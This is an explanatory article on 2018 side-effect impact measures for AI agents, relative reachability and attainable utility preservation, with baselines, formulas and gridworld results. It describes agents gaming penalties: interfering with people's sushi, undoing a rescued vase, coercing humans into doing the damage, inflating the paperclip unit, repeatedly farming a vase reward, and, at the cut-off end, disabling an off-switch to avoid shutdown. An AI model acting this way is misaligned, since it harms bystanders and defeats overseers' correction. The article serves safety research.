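# Impact measures in 2018: relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

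## Penalizing side effects and choosing a baseline

An impact measure reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes its environment. Designers hope this will make the agent avoid needless damage, including kinds that nobody thought to forbid. Two proposals from 2018 provided formulas and test cases for this idea. In June, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. In September, Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for any change, up or down, in its ability to achieve a range of goals.

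*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the usual example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every possible side effect.

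Forbidding all breakage doesn't work either, because some tasks require it. A cooking robot, for example, has to break eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, therefore defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. The broken vase is a side effect, since the robot could have walked around it, but the eggs broken for the omelette are not.

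### The penalized reward

Both proposals belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A *state* $s_t$ is the whole situation at time step $t$, including where the agent and the vase are and whether the vase is intact. An *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does in that state, and one option is the null action ∅, which is to do nothing. The *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the number the agent receives for the action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step the agent must wait for it. Training pushes the agent toward the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

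An impact penalty lowers this reward, so for each action the agent receives only

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the action led to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, a state that represents how things would or should have been. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between them into a number, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily that number counts relative to the task.

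The formula doesn't identify which effects the task needed, so the agent's behavior depends on how heavily $\beta$ weights the penalty. Suppose that breaking the vase saves the robot time worth 2 points, that the omelette earns 50 points, and that each breakage adds 1 to the total of $d$. With any $\beta$ between 2 and 50, the robot avoids the vase and still makes the omelette. Below 2, it breaks the vase, and above 50, it doesn't make the omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a hard constraint because a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would block the omelette however large the reward.

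The designer still has to choose the penalty weight $\beta$. In their later experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever scored best on a performance function that encoded the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. This is a fair way to compare penalties in a toy world, but a designer who had such a function for the real world would have little need for a penalty.

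### What came before, and which paper came when

Amodei and colleagues sketched the penalty in 2016. They expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state may reflect what people want and a disruption moves away from it. Their "very naive" version penalized distance from the initial state, and they pointed out that it would make the agent resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other agents. They then suggested comparing the agent's future with the future under a passive policy, but noted that suddenly stopping is not always passive, as when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

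Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's utility as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the task, $R$ the penalty for impact and $\mu$ a scaling factor. Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world some chance of occurring, they imagine the start signal passing through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. One version of $R$ describes the world by a huge number of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing numbers on the Shanghai stock exchange, and equals the largest difference in any outcome's probability between having the AI on and having it off. They also wanted $u$ bounded, so that no gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

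Separate work on safe exploration trained agents to keep their starting state reachable. Krakovna argued that these reversibility methods were right to consider what the agent could still reach, but wrong to use the starting state as the baseline. She thought the low-impact approach had a better baseline, what would have happened by default, but its distance measure treated breaking a vase and saving one alike. Relative reachability combines that baseline with a measure based on reachability. This analysis also led to the split between baseline and deviation measure, which a designer can choose separately.

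The DeepMind paper on relative reachability gained its stepwise baseline in a 2019 revision. The first version, *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (June 2018), compared two baselines, the starting state and inaction since the start. Turner's post, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), followed in September. Slides by Krakovna (2019) for a talk that February still listed the paper under its first title. The revision, released later in 2019, added the stepwise baseline as a third option and a comparison with attainable utility. Its new title was *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, and the reference list of *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) cites it as a paper from an AI safety workshop at the IJCAI conference.

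### The starting state, and the sushi on the belt

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, $s'_{t+1} = s_0$. It needs no simulation, since the designer only has to record one state. This baseline works well if the agent is the only source of change in its world.

Most worlds also change in ways the agent doesn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test for this, a gridworld (a simulated world of a few squares) with a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish to a person who will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and loses no points for moving. The sushi is irrelevant to the task. But once the person has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. A penalty that compares the present state with the starting state counts that loss against the agent. The agent can lower its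 penalty by pushing the dish off the belt before the person gets to it.

This is interference, in which an agent stops people or natural processes from changing the world in order to keep its own penalty down. Turner calls the incentive to do this clinginess. It might be mistaken for caution, and it gets worse as the agent's power grows, because a more powerful agent can prevent more changes.

### Inaction since the start, and the rescued vase

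The obvious fix is to compare the current world with the one that would exist now if the agent had never acted. After ten steps, the baseline is the state that ten null actions from $s_0$ would have produced. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the eating no longer counts against the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein used this baseline, and the June 2018 paper preferred it to the starting state.

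The inaction baseline requires more knowledge, because someone has to simulate a history that never took place. For a real AI system, that history is also odd. Replying to a comment under his earlier post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner observed that if an agent did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another. Armstrong and Levinstein had raised much the same worry in a footnote. The imagined history also diverges from the real one over time. *Towards a New Impact Measure* compares the two to nonparallel lines, and predicts that an agent tied to this baseline would eventually be protecting the opportunities of an outdated trajectory.

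Offsetting is a fault that shows up even in a tiny world. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the conveyor belt in place of the sushi. If the agent does nothing, the vase falls off the end and breaks. The agent earns 50 points, once, for taking the vase off the belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, and moving loses no points. The vase ends up broken in the do-nothing baseline, so an intact vase is a deviation at every step from then on.

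To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the penalty is 2 points for each step the vase is safely off the belt, with no discounting. The agent takes the vase off on step 4.

- If it leaves the vase alone after that, it incurs the penalty on steps 4 to 20, which is 17 steps and 34 points. It ends with 50 − 34 = 16.
- If it puts the vase back on step 6, it incurs the penalty on steps 4 and 5 only. It ends with 50 − 4 = 46, and the vase breaks.

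Changing $\beta$ doesn't help. With a penalty of $c$ per step the two plans earn $50 - 17c$ and $50 - 2c$, and the second is larger for every positive $c$. Once $c$ passes about 3, keeping the vase safe is worse than never touching it, while rescuing it and then destroying it stays profitable until $c$ reaches 25. Undoing the task's result after the fact in this way is *ex post* offsetting. (An agent might also arrange the compensation in advance, which is *ex ante* offsetting.)

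The arithmetic assumes that $d$ is positive for a rescued vase. This is true of a symmetric distance, but it need not be true of a measure that counts only irreversible losses, because the agent could still break the vase later. The June 2018 paper relied on this to deal with offsetting through the deviation measure. The offsetting problem returns if $d$ also takes account of how long it takes to reach a state, since breaking the vase takes a few more steps when it is safe on the floor.

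Krakovna later said the reward was partly to blame. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she recalled that in her first version of this gridworld, the agent kept pushing the vase off the belt and back on to collect the 50 points again. She then changed the gridworld so that a returned vase always stayed ahead of the agent. A reward for every step on which the vase is intact would describe the task better. In the example above, the agent has no incentive to offset once this reward exceeds 2 points a step.

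### Other people's reactions

Inaction since the start has a further difficulty, which led Turner toward a different comparison. It brings clinginess back, because the agent is penalized for how people respond to its actions. Suppose an agent pushes a vase to the left and a human then decides to break it. The vase would be whole if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* concludes that an agent held responsible for every such reaction has a reason to deprive people of their freedom to react.

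Turner's remedy in that post was to evaluate the plan one step at a time, using two simulations for each step. In the first, the machine follows its plan through that step and then stops. In the second, it stops just before that step. The method attributes an effect to the step if it appears only in the first simulation and also occurs in the real outcome. Turner added the second condition because someone who pushes a vase off a table and catches it has broken nothing, even though the vase would have broken if they had stopped after the push.

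This scheme doesn't hold the agent responsible for what the human freely decides, which creates the opposite problem. The agent can get the human to do the damage, by threats or by more direct coercion. Turner later called this scapegoating, and in the earlier post he doubted that anyone could separate "makes a person break the vase at gunpoint" from "acts, and a person then breaks the vase" without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. A commenter was less sure of the dilemma, because holding people in stasis is itself a very large effect, so a penalty that covers human reactions might just teach the agent to avoid undue influence. By September Turner thought he could avoid the problem by measuring changes in the agent's own abilities instead of effects on the world.

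### Inaction in place of the latest action

The step-by-step comparison remained in use as the stepwise inaction baseline. Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the state that would have followed from the actual state $s_t$ if the agent had done nothing on that one step. After each action, the next comparison starts from the new actual state.

In the vase example, the agent now receives a 2-point penalty for the rescue only once, on step 4. On step 5 the vase is off the belt whether or not the agent acts, so there is no further penalty. Putting it back would depart from the default again and add another 2-point penalty. The agent ends with 48 points if it leaves the vase safe and 46 if it returns it to the belt. The sushi adds no penalty either, since the person eats it in both branches. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives preventing ex post offsetting as a reason for penalizing actions individually.

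But a baseline that resets at each step misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a high building. One step later, the penalty compares a vase in the air with a vase in the agent's grip, which may look like a small difference. By the time the vase hits the pavement, it would smash even if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for the smash. Influence over people escapes the penalty in the same way, because their reactions mostly come later.

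Inaction rollouts let a stepwise baseline account for delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks after the agent drops it. After each action, the designer's model simulates the agent doing nothing from two starting points, the state the action produced and the stepwise baseline state, and the penalty compares the two resulting sequences. The vase breaks in the first sequence but not in the second, so the penalty applies at the step when the agent let go. Turner's version similarly lets the agent wait out the rest of its plan before measuring. Both methods depend on the model's forecasts, so neither penalizes a butterfly effect that the model can't trace.

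### What remains wrong with the stepwise baseline

Doing nothing can cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where taking no action at any moment would lead to a crash. The crash would also spill the coffee in the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it. The heavy box example has the same problem. Resetting the baseline at every step makes it worse, because inaction from the start would have left the car parked. A better default, such as "keep following the road", would fix this, but it is hard to define one without reference to the task.

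The objection that changed Krakovna's mind concerns effects that the agent has started and should stop. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's forum name) describes an agent that must leave the house to go to the store. Once it opens the door, an open door becomes the default, so the agent has no reason to close it behind itself, even if this lets in strangers or bad weather.

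Her second example shows that rollouts don't fix this problem. An agent accelerates along a straight road toward its destination. If it then does nothing, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The rollout includes this collision, so the agent receives a penalty for it when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default, so driving on adds no penalty and stopping may add one. If the baseline were inaction since the start, the pedestrian's death would still count as a side effect, and braking would reduce the penalty.

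Braking here and closing the door are both forms of offsetting, so a designer wants some offsetting, but the stepwise baseline suppresses all of it. Vika proposes returning to a baseline where the agent has done nothing since the start, and using the task reward to protect the results that should last, for example by giving points for every step the vase stays intact. Where that is impractical and rewards are rare, the baseline could restart each time the agent earns one. Daniel Filan, who interviewed her for AXRP, asked how a reward could cover all the good that follows from, say, a cure for cancer. She said she wasn't sure, and called the choice of baseline an open problem. That seems right, because relying on the reward function brings back some of the careful specification that impact measures were meant to spare the designer.

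Stuart Armstrong showed that these penalties can be time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. His follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the inconsistency to penalties that optimize over the agent's possible policies, as attainable utility does, and not to the baseline's per-step reset, which was an obvious possible cause.

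| Baseline | Interference | Offsetting the task's result | Delayed harm | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Counts when it arrives | Little: one recorded state |
| Inaction since the start | Only against reactions to the agent's own acts | Yes, if $d$ is positive for the rescued vase | Counts when it arrives, so undoing it pays | Simulating a whole history without the agent |
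| Stepwise inaction | No, but scapegoating is possible | No | Missed without rollouts; with them, counts in advance, but undoing it doesn't pay | Defining "doing nothing" in mid-task |

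## Relative reachability: measuring the loss of reachable states

With a baseline chosen, the designer still needs a deviation measure. Relative reachability bases it on which states the agent could still get to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018, revised 2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

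Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is separate from the one for rewards. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, and the $\max$ is over policies. A state's reachability from itself is 1, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state a hundred steps away has about 0.37.

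If $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability does not depend on how long the agent takes to reach $y$. It is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach $y$, which is either 1 or 0 in a deterministic environment.

### Why returning to the baseline is the wrong test

The obvious deviation measure is the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the baseline. This is *unreachability*:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

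If the agent breaks a vase that is whole in the baseline, it can never reach the baseline again, so the penalty is 1, and it stays 1 even if the agent breaks a hundred vases. Krakovna called this a "what the hell effect", because an agent that has already lost the baseline has no reason to avoid further damage. A cooking robot would incur the full penalty by breaking the first egg. The stepwise baseline helps a little because it resets after each action, so a second breakage adds another 1 to the penalty. But a single action that breaks a hundred vases still gets no larger a penalty than one that breaks one.

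The Box gridworld, from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds suite, tests for this fault. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push it but not pull it. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, and the agent can't get it out again. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back later. But after pushing it back, the agent is on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both paths, so the agent takes the shorter one.

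### The formula

Relative reachability compares the actual state with the baseline over every state the world could be in:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{\sum_{s} L(s)}{|\mathcal{S}|}, \qquad L(s) = \max\big(0,\, R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is their number. The loss for state $s$, $L(s)$, is how easily the agent could reach $s$ from the baseline minus how easily it can reach $s$ from its current state. The $\max$ replaces any gain with 0, which Krakovna and colleagues call truncation. The average over all states is between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if the agent can reach every state at least as easily as it could from the baseline.

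In the Box gridworld, once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state where the box is elsewhere. Pushing the box to the right makes fewer states unreachable, so the penalty is smaller. With a suitable penalty weight $\beta$, the longer path is better.

The truncation applies to each state separately, so making one state more reachable can't make up for making another less reachable. An appendix to the paper gives an example with two vases. In the baseline only the first vase is whole, and in the actual state only the second is. The number of broken vases is the same, but the undiscounted penalty is 1/4, because one of the four possible configurations is reachable only from the baseline.

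This is the main difference from *empowerment*, an older measure of an agent's control over its environment. Empowerment is the highest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state, so it is high when the agent can reliably reach many states. An agent that maximized it would avoid irreversible damage, but it would also take the sushi from the diner to keep its options open. Penalizing only a drop in empowerment relative to the baseline would miss some damage. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, it might lose access to some states and gain access to as many others, leaving its empowerment unchanged.

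### How the penalty grows with the damage

The numbers in this example come from the formula, not an experiment. Suppose a room has $n$ vases, the agent can break each one separately, and there is no discounting. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are $2^n$ configurations, all reachable from a baseline in which every vase is whole. Once the agent has broken $k$ vases, only the $2^{n-k}$ configurations with those vases broken remain reachable. The fraction of configurations lost is $1 - 2^{-k}$, regardless of $n$.

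| Vases broken | Penalty | Added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Unlike the unreachability penalty, the relative reachability penalty grows with the damage, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before. The stepwise baseline doesn't change this, since breaking the $k$-th vase then adds a one-time penalty of $2^{-k}$. With $\beta = 100$, the penalty is 50 points for the first vase and about a tenth of a point for the tenth. So the "what the hell effect" returns in a milder form, and an agent whose task requires breaking several things has little reason to avoid breaking another.

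Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value some states much more than others. Weights could also remove the flattening. Suppose all the weight is split equally among the $n$ configurations in which exactly one vase is whole. Breaking $k$ vases then puts $k$ of these configurations out of reach, and the penalty is $k/n$, so each broken vase adds the same amount. A designer who cares ten times as much about an heirloom vase as about the others can give its configuration ten times the weight. Putting all the weight on the baseline state reduces the penalty to plain unreachability. The penalty therefore depends heavily on the weights, and choosing them requires some of the knowledge about what matters that the designer hoped not to need.

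### Counting delayed losses

With the stepwise baseline, the measure also has to cover damage that arrives later. Krakovna and colleagues do this by replacing the reachability of each state $s$ with its average along an inaction rollout. If $x_k$ is the state that follows $x$ after $k$ null actions, the rollout value is

$$RV_s(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(x_k; s)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. In a deterministic world, the agent can compute this sum recursively. Taking out the term for $k=0$ leaves a sum that starts one step later, which is $\gamma$ times the rollout value of the next state. Writing $I(x)$ for the state that follows $x$ after one null action,

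$$RV_s(x) = (1-\gamma)R(x;s) + \gamma\, RV_s(I(x))$$

The recursion printed in the paper puts the factor $1-\gamma$ in front of both terms, which doesn't follow from the definition. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this recursion would reduce the weight of each further step about a hundredfold and almost remove delayed effects from the sum.

Suppose an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. The agent could still rescue the vase during those two steps, so without discounting in $R$, every state with a whole vase has reachability 1 until the vase breaks and 0 afterward. The rollout value is $1-\gamma^2$, compared with 1 if the agent had kept the vase off the belt, so the loss is $\gamma^2$, or 0.98 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The penalty for putting the vase on the belt is therefore almost as large as the penalty for smashing it. Turner's version compares the two rollouts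 at a single later step, which is simpler to compute but misses anything that happens after that step.

### The gridworld results

For the 2019 revision, Krakovna and colleagues tested each deviation measure with each baseline. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every state and updates it from experience. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The agent's rate of random exploration fell from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000 and stayed at 0 for the rest. The agent built its reachability table from the transitions it had seen, but a perfect simulator supplied the outcomes of null actions. The researchers tuned $\beta$ separately for each penalty in each gridworld and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

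They scaled the scores so that 1 is the best possible behavior and 0 is the unsafe behavior that each gridworld tests for. The table uses words where the paper describes a result without a number.

| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Unreachability, starting state | No interference | No offsetting | 0 |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | Near 1 | No offsetting | 0 |
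| RR, starting state | 0 | No offsetting | Near 1 |
| RR with discounting, inaction since the start | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| RR without discounting, inaction since the start | Near 1 | No offsetting | Near 1 |
| RR, stepwise inaction | Near 1 | No offsetting | Near 1 |

An agent with no penalty already does well in Sushi and Vase, because these two gridworlds test whether a penalty introduces bad behavior. They provide the evidence that relative reachability does no harm of its own. Only Box tests whether a penalty prevents damage that the agent would otherwise do, so the evidence that relative reachability prevents side effects comes from one small puzzle.

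Unreachability with the starting state as baseline avoids interference in Sushi only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices. Relative reachability with the same baseline penalizes the loss of the sushi, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

The Vase column shows the effect of discounting when the baseline is inaction since the start. Without discounting, rescuing the vase incurs no penalty, because the agent could still let it break, so there is nothing to offset. With discounting, if the broken-vase state is five steps away instead of zero, as in the baseline, its reachability is 0.95 instead of 1. Even this small loss is reason enough to put the vase back, because the agent has already collected its reward and moving doesn't reduce that reward.

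Without discounting, the agent receives no penalty for any change it could eventually undo. A robot that emptied every shelf in a library would receive no penalty if it could reshelve the books within a year. A designer who also wants to penalize reversible disruption needs discounting, and Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a discounted penalty needs the stepwise baseline too.

### What counts as a state

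The exact formula requires the reachability of every state from every other. Twenty vases have about a million configurations, which makes more than a trillion pairs even without counting the agent's position. Krakovna and colleagues accept that this is intractable beyond gridworlds and propose using a set of representative states, with a learned policy for reaching each one. Krakovna adds that an agent doesn't know all the states when its training begins. Discounted reachability also measures only the time needed to reach a state, so a state one very costly step away counts as easy to reach.

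A deeper problem is that the penalty depends on how someone chooses to define a state. Suppose a room contains one vase and the agent's model distinguishes only "whole" from "broken". Breaking the vase loses one of two states, for a penalty of 0.5. If the model also records which of nine places on a shelf the whole vase occupies, breaking it loses nine of ten states, and the penalty for the same damage is 0.9. In a model that tracked every air molecule, the agent could hardly restore any past state exactly, and walking across the room would look irreversible.

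Turner made this objection in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He argued that relative reachability would need "both a sensible world state representation and a perfect distance metric" to scale, and he doubted that either has a simple core. He also complained that the measure doesn't seem to discourage an agent from gaining power. This follows from the truncation, because the measure doesn't penalize gains in reachability.

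The 2019 revision offers a partial answer, which is to give the agent credit for reaching states similar to the target. With a distance $\delta$ between states, Krakovna and colleagues define

$$R_\delta(x;y) = (1-\gamma_r)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_r^k\, e^{-\delta(z_k,\, y)}\Big]$$

where $z_k$ is the state the agent is in after following $\pi$ for $k$ steps from $x$. An exact match earns a credit of 1, and the credit shrinks toward 0 as the distance grows. If $\delta$ is infinite for everything except an exact match, the original definition returns. This would handle the air molecules, provided that $\delta$ is tiny for a shifted molecule and large for a broken vase. But that is exactly the distance metric that Turner thought would be hard to find, and the gridworld experiments used exact states, so they don't test the idea.

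Relative reachability would miss some harms even with a good representation of states. Krakovna noted that people may care about effects that don't reduce future options. For example, a household robot that reads someone's diary and puts it back leaves all future options open. In a February 2019 talk, Krakovna listed as an open question whether measuring side effects is useful at all, or whether agents could learn to avoid them from human feedback. The paper describes a built-in penalty as probably more robust than learning from feedback, but reports no experiment comparing the two.

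### Future tasks

The formula also lacked a justification for using an average over reachable states. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derive a very similar formula from the simpler idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, an agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it.

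The future task approach adds a reward for being able to complete an unknown future task. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. If the goal is $n$ steps away, the task is worth $\gamma^n$, so the expected value of the future task is the average reachability of all states. The designer has to define only the range of possible future tasks, not the side effects.

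With this reward alone, the agent interferes again. It takes the sushi off the belt because some future tasks might involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues define the problem by setting the task reward to zero and comparing policies by the future-task reward alone. An *interference incentive* exists if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In their simplest example, there are two possible goals, and the agent can either stay in the first state or take the default action, which moves it irreversibly to a second. Both goals are reachable from the first state, but only one is reachable from the second. If the goals are equally likely, staying always earns more, so the agent avoids the default action.

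The remedy is a hypothetical reference agent. While the real agent works on its task, the method follows the baseline policy from the start for the same number of steps. The future task then begins for both agents, each from its own state, and pays only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, a deterministic world gives

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}) = \gamma^{n'} - \max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n,\, 0)$$

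The last term is the relative reachability penalty for that goal. The term before it depends only on the baseline. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent can't influence that term, so the two methods create the same incentives. With a stepwise baseline the incentives would differ, because the agent's earlier actions affect later baselines, and the agent could get more reward by keeping the sushi reachable in them.

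The proof about interference uses the same line. The reward for a goal can never exceed $\gamma^{n'}$, and an agent that follows the baseline policy receives that maximum. So in a deterministic environment, no policy earns more future-task reward than the baseline policy, and the agent has no reason to interfere.

Krakovna and colleagues leave the general case with chance events to future work, and a small calculation with their formula shows the difficulty. Suppose a goal takes either one step or three from the baseline state, with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the real agent is also in that state, the two agents' step counts vary independently and the task is worth about 0.77. If the real agent moves to a state from which the goal always takes one step, the task is worth about 0.81, so the agent does better on that goal by departing from the baseline.

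In the experiments, agents that computed the future-task reward without a neural network caused no side effects in three gridworlds: Box, one with a vase on the shortest path, and a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. With the reference agent, they also left the sushi alone. This computation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An agent that estimated the rewards with a neural network could handle that puzzle and averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the future-task reward. In Sushi, the neural-network agent interfered 0.05 times per episode when it used the reference agent and 0.64 times when it didn't.

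The proof doesn't cover offsetting, which arises only when the agent has a task reward to collect first. The method uses discounting and a baseline of inaction since the start, the combination that scored 0 on the conveyor-belt Vase test in 2019. The equivalence implies that a future-task agent should also put the rescued vase back on the belt, but the 2020 experiments didn't include that test.

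## Attainable utility preservation: penalizing changes in the ability to achieve goals

Relative reachability penalizes only the loss of options, so an agent can gain any number of new ones without a penalty. Turner wanted to penalize such gains too. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he started from the intuition that a bad impact is a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals. He then dropped the word "bad" and defined impact as any change, up or down, in the ability to achieve goals.

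A decrease in the ability to achieve goals is an opportunity cost. An agent that makes one paperclip can still do almost everything else with its remaining energy, but an agent that turns the planet into paperclips can't. An increase is a gain of power, as when an agent develops a powerful general-purpose algorithm and becomes better at almost any goal it might have. Turner thought measuring humanity's ability to achieve its goals would be too complicated, so his penalty uses the agent's own ability as a proxy.

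### Attainable utility and the penalty

The 2018 formulas work with histories instead of states. After each action $a_t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, and $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. A utility function $u$ represents a goal by giving a stretch of history a score between 0 and 1. The *attainable utility* of $u$ is the score the agent could expect if it took action $a_t$ and then pursued $u$ as well as possible for $m$ more steps:

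$$Q_u(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+m}}\big[u(h_{t:t+m})\big]$$

Each $\max$ picks the best next action, and each $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what the agent might observe, using the probabilities in its model of the world. Turner compares attainable utility to the additional dollars a person could earn within a year, not the dollars they already have. After shutdown the agent observes nothing more, so all its attainable utilities are 0.

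The penalty for an action adds up the changes over all goals:

$$\text{Penalty}(h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{u} 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\big]\Big|$$

Here $\ell(u)$ is the length of a program that computes $u$, so each extra bit halves a goal's weight. Because of the absolute value, the penalty treats gains in the ability to achieve a goal the same as losses. In $h_{\text{action}}$ the agent follows its plan through the current action and then does nothing for the rest of the plan, while in $h_{\text{inaction}}$ it stops one action earlier. This comparison uses the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts. If the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down, the penalty for walking compares "open, walk, wait" with "open, wait, wait".

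Some changes, such as a temporary self-improvement, fade before the plan ends. Turner therefore suggests also measuring attainable utility right after the action and using the larger of the two penalties.

The sum runs over every computable utility function, so a real agent needs a finite set of auxiliary goals. Turner suspected that for an advanced agent the choice of goals would hardly matter, because power helps with almost any goal. He even considered using just one, either the agent's own goal or staying switched on.

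### One paperclip as the unit of impact

The raw penalty has no natural scale, so Turner measures it against a small reference action. The designer builds a device that makes one paperclip, using very little energy, whenever the agent sends a signal. *ImpactUnit* is the penalty for sending that signal, and the agent recalculates it at every step. The agent then maximizes

$$u'_A = u_A - \frac{P_0 + P_1 + \cdots + P_n}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}$$

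where $u_A$ is its score on the task, $P_0$ to $P_n$ are the penalties for the successive actions in its plan, and $N$ is its impact budget. Since $u_A$ is at most 1 and doing nothing never scores below 0, the agent won't choose a plan whose scaled penalties add up to more than 1. The budget therefore limits its total impact to that of $N$ paperclips. Turner's idea was to start with a small $N$ and raise it until the agent becomes useful. He admitted that nobody would know which new plans a higher budget allows before trying it, and that greedy designers could abuse the scheme.

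The agent could cheat by making paperclip production more disruptive, since a larger ImpactUnit shrinks all the scaled penalties. To prevent this, Turner gives a penalty of 1.01 to every action that the agent expects to increase ImpactUnit, which is more than any task can earn. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, expected this rule to exclude about half of all actions by default, and Turner called that "a great point".

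The agent also has to remember its past penalties, because it makes a new plan at every step. Otherwise, an agent that kept having bad luck with a button could press it forever, with a fresh budget each time. In the full version, past penalties count against any plan that involves acting, until a long period such as a hundred years is over.

### Paint and a closet

Turner works through a small example with $N = 1$ and ImpactUnit set to 0.5. The agent stands beside a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. It can do nothing, knock over the bucket (which paints the next square), or enter the closet and never come out. The four auxiliary goals each have a weight of 1/4. The agent's own goal is to have the square painted.

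| Attainable utility of | After doing nothing | After painting | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square not painted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent not in the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Painting changes one of the four values, for a penalty of 1/4. Dividing by $N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit} = 0.5$ gives a scaled penalty of 1/2, so the final utility is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. Entering the closet changes two values, for a penalty of 1/2 and a scaled penalty of 1. The square stays unpainted, so the final utility is $0 - 1 = -1$. Doing nothing scores 0. The agent therefore paints the square and then does nothing.

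Every change in this example is a loss, so a penalty on losses alone would give the same numbers.

### The off-switch

In the next example, avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can achieve. The agent is on the leftmost of three squares in a row. Its three equally weighted auxiliary goals are to be on the left, center and right squares. A human may shut the agent off unless it disables its off-switch first.

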